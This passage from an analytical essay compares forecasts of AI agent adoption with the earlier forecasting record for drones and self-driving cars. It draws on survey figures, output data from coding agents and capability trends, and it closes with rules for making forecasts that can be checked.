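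In 2024, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the businesses' own, giving 5.4 percent against an actual 5.7. For mid-2026 the businesses did much better, because a no-change forecast would have given 18 percent. Like the FAA's one-year forecasts, the businesses' forecasts cover a short period, and most of those who will be users at its end have already started.

Forecasts of AI's effects on companies were less accurate. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. About half as many reported a reduction a year later, for an error ratio of about 2. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expect a reduction in the coming year.

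### Accounts, trials and working agents

Surveys of how many organisations use agents disagree by more than the two drone registers do.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, chief information officers | Organisations that have deployed agents | 17% |
| McKinsey, firms with revenue up to $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| McKinsey, larger firms | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
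| KPMG, large firms | Deploying agents | 62% |
| Genpact | Agents in production | 79% |
| Genpact | Agents used broadly and consistently | 20% |

The Gartner figure comes from *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, which also reports that more than 60 percent of organisations expect to deploy agents within two years. The two Genpact figures come from EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). They describe the same respondents, so the fourfold difference is due only to the choice of question.

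For AI in general, Allen compares three careful surveys from late 2025, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI, and 78 percent of workers had an employer that used AI. The share of firms is lower partly because large firms adopt AI first, and firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) estimates from spending data that 46.6 percent of businesses use AI, but Ramp sells expense software and its customers may be unusual.

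The Census Bureau has also changed its question about AI use twice. In November 2025 it stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, which almost doubled the reported rate. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since October 2026 the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", after an executive order required the new term. The reported rate was 24.6 percent before this change and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two surveys, so the new wording seems to have made little difference.

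Consumer agents have the same problem. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that about a quarter of those who set up Muse use it every day, which would be roughly 2.5 million people.

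Muse grew very quickly by any of these measures. But a forecast of "10 million users" by late October would have matched the number of accounts exactly and been four times the number of daily users. Zuckerberg also said Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. Whether Meta meets that aim will depend heavily on which users it counts.

### More code, slightly more software

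The best evidence so far of how much work agents do comes from software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared their output.

| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without |
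|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Published releases | 1.3 |

In four app stores they also found more new apps but no increase in total use. Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. That is low. For illustration, suppose code X and human review H matter equally, and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives

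output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. If X becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent. More review time or less need for review would raise output much more.

The study is not enough to determine how agents will affect the wider economy. It leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where agents may have done more. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only from ratings and downloads. They also warn that programming is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so the figures may not apply to other work.

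Meanwhile, agents' capabilities are improving fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with answers that can be checked.

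Completing a task half the time is enough when someone can easily tell success from failure, but not when nobody checks the work. An agent that gets each of ten linked steps right 95 percent of the time completes all ten about 60 percent of the time. METR also tested tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

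### Two views of how fast agents will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that progress in AI methods, the building of useful products and people's adoption of those products each have their own pace. Where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations adopt a tool only as fast as they can establish that it is reliable, decide who is liable for its errors and rearrange their work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

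Self-driving cars are one of their examples, because developers could learn to handle rare events only by driving on real roads, cautiously at first. On this view, an agent's test score is weak evidence of when a hospital or bank will let it work alone.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports them. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of respondents attributed some of their company's profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Buyers have also been disappointed, as launch customers of other technologies were. Gartner (2025) reported that 45 percent of marketing technology leaders trying or using vendors' agents said the agents performed worse than promised.

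The opposing case is that agents are software, so a company can copy one at almost no cost, nobody needs a certificate to use one, and an improved model reaches every customer at once. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, economists who run a regular survey of American workers, found that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did over the same time after their introduction. About 40 percent of working-age adults had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. Allen reports that 41 percent of the workforce used it for work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

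Slow organisations may also be less of an obstacle to AI than to earlier technologies, because employees can start using AI without waiting for their employer, which they couldn't do with self-driving cars in a taxi fleet. Allen cites early surveys in which many workers used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval.

Some authors expect the pace to increase further because AI now helps build better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's latest findings make full automation of AI research look much closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the findings to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that was widely considered aggressive. Forecasts of what AI can do have therefore sometimes been too cautious, while forecasts of its effects on companies have been too bold.

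Both sides can accept all of this evidence and still disagree about whether, and how soon, better models will remove the need for human checking. The fast view is already largely right if using supervised agents counts as adoption, but the evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor if only agents that work alone count.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with drones and self-driving vehicles works for some features of agents and fails for others.

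A robotaxi's mistake can kill someone, but most mistakes by AI agents do less harm because a person can delete a bad draft or reject faulty code. Supervised agents have therefore spread much as Level 2 driver assistance did, while unsupervised agents look more like robotaxis. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT leaders in mid-2025 and found that 75 percent were trying or using some form of agent, but only 15 percent were considering fully autonomous ones. Plumb (2026) reports that 56 percent of companies with autonomous agents allowed or planned to allow some software changes without human review, down from 75 percent a month earlier. Attitudes rarely change that fast, so part of the fall probably comes from differences in who answered the survey.

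**Licensing.** No regulator licenses agents in general, and no single rule is holding the market back, so a forecaster can't repeat AUVSI's mistake of counting on a rule by a given date. But companies have their own approval procedures, which can also slow adoption. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75 percent of 1,667 executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. A serious accident could also lead to new rules, as a crash led California to suspend Cruise's permits.

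**Hardware.** Self-driving cars are mostly a poor guide to AI agents here, because Waymo had to build or convert a car for every few dozen riders a day, while Meta opened 10 million accounts in six weeks. But agents do need computing power. Blake cites a McKinsey estimate that agents use 5 to 30 times as much computation as chatbot queries. About 20 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI, so cost could slow the spread of agents even though copying them is free.

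Agents resemble camera drones more than robotaxis, because anyone can buy them cheaply and try them on new jobs. Forecasters who list uses in advance will probably miss some. Building software in-house instead of buying it may already be one of these. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Gartner's forecast covers agents inside business applications, so it would not count companies that use agents to avoid buying applications.

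The FAA has a register of drones, and California collects ride and mileage data from robotaxi companies. There is no equivalent for AI agents. Most figures on their use come from vendors, or from consultancies that sell advice on adopting them, and the official American survey covers AI in general, not agents specifically. Errors in forecasts of agents will therefore be harder to detect than errors in forecasts of drones.

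**Help with its own development.** Unlike drones, AI agents help to improve their own technology. Mowshowitz summarises METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow the process. The history of drones and cars does not help to estimate this effect, which would make capability forecasts too low but would increase use only where lack of capability is the obstacle.

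### Widening one forecast

Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents per Fortune 500 company by 2028 is a useful worked example because it has a number, a date and a starting point. For the forecast to come true, the number of agents would have to grow about 21-fold every year from 2025. The total would be 75 million agents across the 500 companies, or more than two for each of their roughly 31 million employees.

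The drone and vehicle forecasts most relevant to AI agents are those made without an established count, for a date no more than eight years ahead. Eight of the forecasts scored in earlier sections meet both conditions. The last column divides Gartner's forecast of 150,000 by each error ratio, which gives the outcome if Gartner's forecast is wrong by the same proportion.

| Earlier forecast | Error ratio | Agents per company in 2028 |
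|---|---|---|
| Volpe Center 2013, commercial drones in 2021 | 0.016 | 9.6 million |
| FAA 2012, commercial drones in 2017 | 0.09 | 1.7 million |
| FAA 2020, large drones in 2024 | 0.1 | 1.5 million |
| FAA 2016, commercial drone fleet in 2020 | 1.11 | 135,000 |
| AUVSI 2013, farm drones sold by 2017 | 9.2 | 16,000 |
| Linkel 2019, daily drone missions in 2022 | At least 14 | At most 11,000 |
| FAA 2016, commercial drone sales in 2020 | 29 | 5,200 |
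| IHS 2018, self-driving vehicle sales in 2025 | About 200 | 750 |

The middle estimate, halfway between the fourth and fifth rows on a logarithmic scale, is about 47,000 agents. Without the highest and lowest rows, the estimates range from 5,200 to 1.7 million. That range is too narrow to rely on, because if Gartner's error were a ninth independent draw from the same distribution as these eight, it would have only a five-in-nine chance of falling within the range of the middle six, and a seven-in-nine chance of falling within the range of all eight.

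Adjusting for how late past forecasts were gives a lower estimate. The median government statement about self-driving vehicles was almost a year late, and the median company promise was at least 4.9 years late, counting abandoned projects as later than all others. If companies reach 150,000 agents one year late, in 2029, and the number grows from 15 by the same factor each year, they will have about 15,000 in 2028. If they are five years late, they will have about 470 in 2028. These delays are for self-driving vehicles, which people mostly expected too early, while three of the eight forecasts in the table were for drones that proved far more numerous than expected.

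Which of these answers is right depends on what Gartner counts as an agent. An employee can create a simple agent in minutes, so the total created could easily pass 150,000, much as camera drones passed the early forecasts. Far fewer are likely to do delegated work without someone checking the result, so a cautious forecaster would publish a separate number for them.

Two technologies are a weak basis for conclusions about AI agents. Five of the eight forecasts came from one government department, so the errors are not independent, and the same sudden fall in drone prices explains two of the three forecasts that were far too low. Drones and self-driving cars are both physical machines that can injure people, and they reached the market in the same decade. Their forecasts also erred in different directions, which is why the range is so wide. Extending the limit to nine years would add one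 forecast that was 20 times too low and one that was 120 times too high, but leave the middle estimate unchanged. The unchanged estimate is mildly reassuring about the cutoff, but it doesn't show whether agents are comparable to drones and cars. A sound reference class would include dozens of technologies, among them software that spread without new hardware.

### Rules for forecasters

A forecast of AI agents should state what it counts, who will count it and on what date. Gartner could make its application forecast testable by choosing 500 widely sold business applications in advance and publishing a test for whether each contains an agent. For a consumer product, the forecaster should say whether the number means accounts, weekly users or daily users. Where an official survey exists, it is simplest to forecast its result and quote the question's wording.

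Capability, permission and use also need separate forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that agents will be able to process insurance claims reliably by 2028. If they can, there might be a 60 percent chance that most insurers will let them do so without review, and if insurers allow it, a 50 percent chance that agents will handle at least a tenth of claims. The chance of all three is 24 percent, far below the 80 percent for capability alone. Separate forecasts also show which judgement was wrong. They could have shown robotaxi forecasters who assumed that a working car would soon become a national service whether engineering, permits or customer demand was behind schedule.

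A range is useful only if the forecaster says how likely the outcome is to fall inside it, which the FAA never did for its low and high cases. Deloitte's range of $35 billion to $45 billion for 2030 is narrower than the FAA's typical five-year error, even though the FAA had a register of drones to work from.

Forecasters should score their old forecasts every year, including those that have not come due, and compare them with a simple rule, such as assuming no change or repeating last year's increase. If the definition of what they count changes, they should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one year. The FAA's 2026 edition did this for drones by keeping the cumulative count as its high case. The Census Bureau's AI series has a break with no overlapping survey to connect the figures before and after it, so its users have had to work around the gap.
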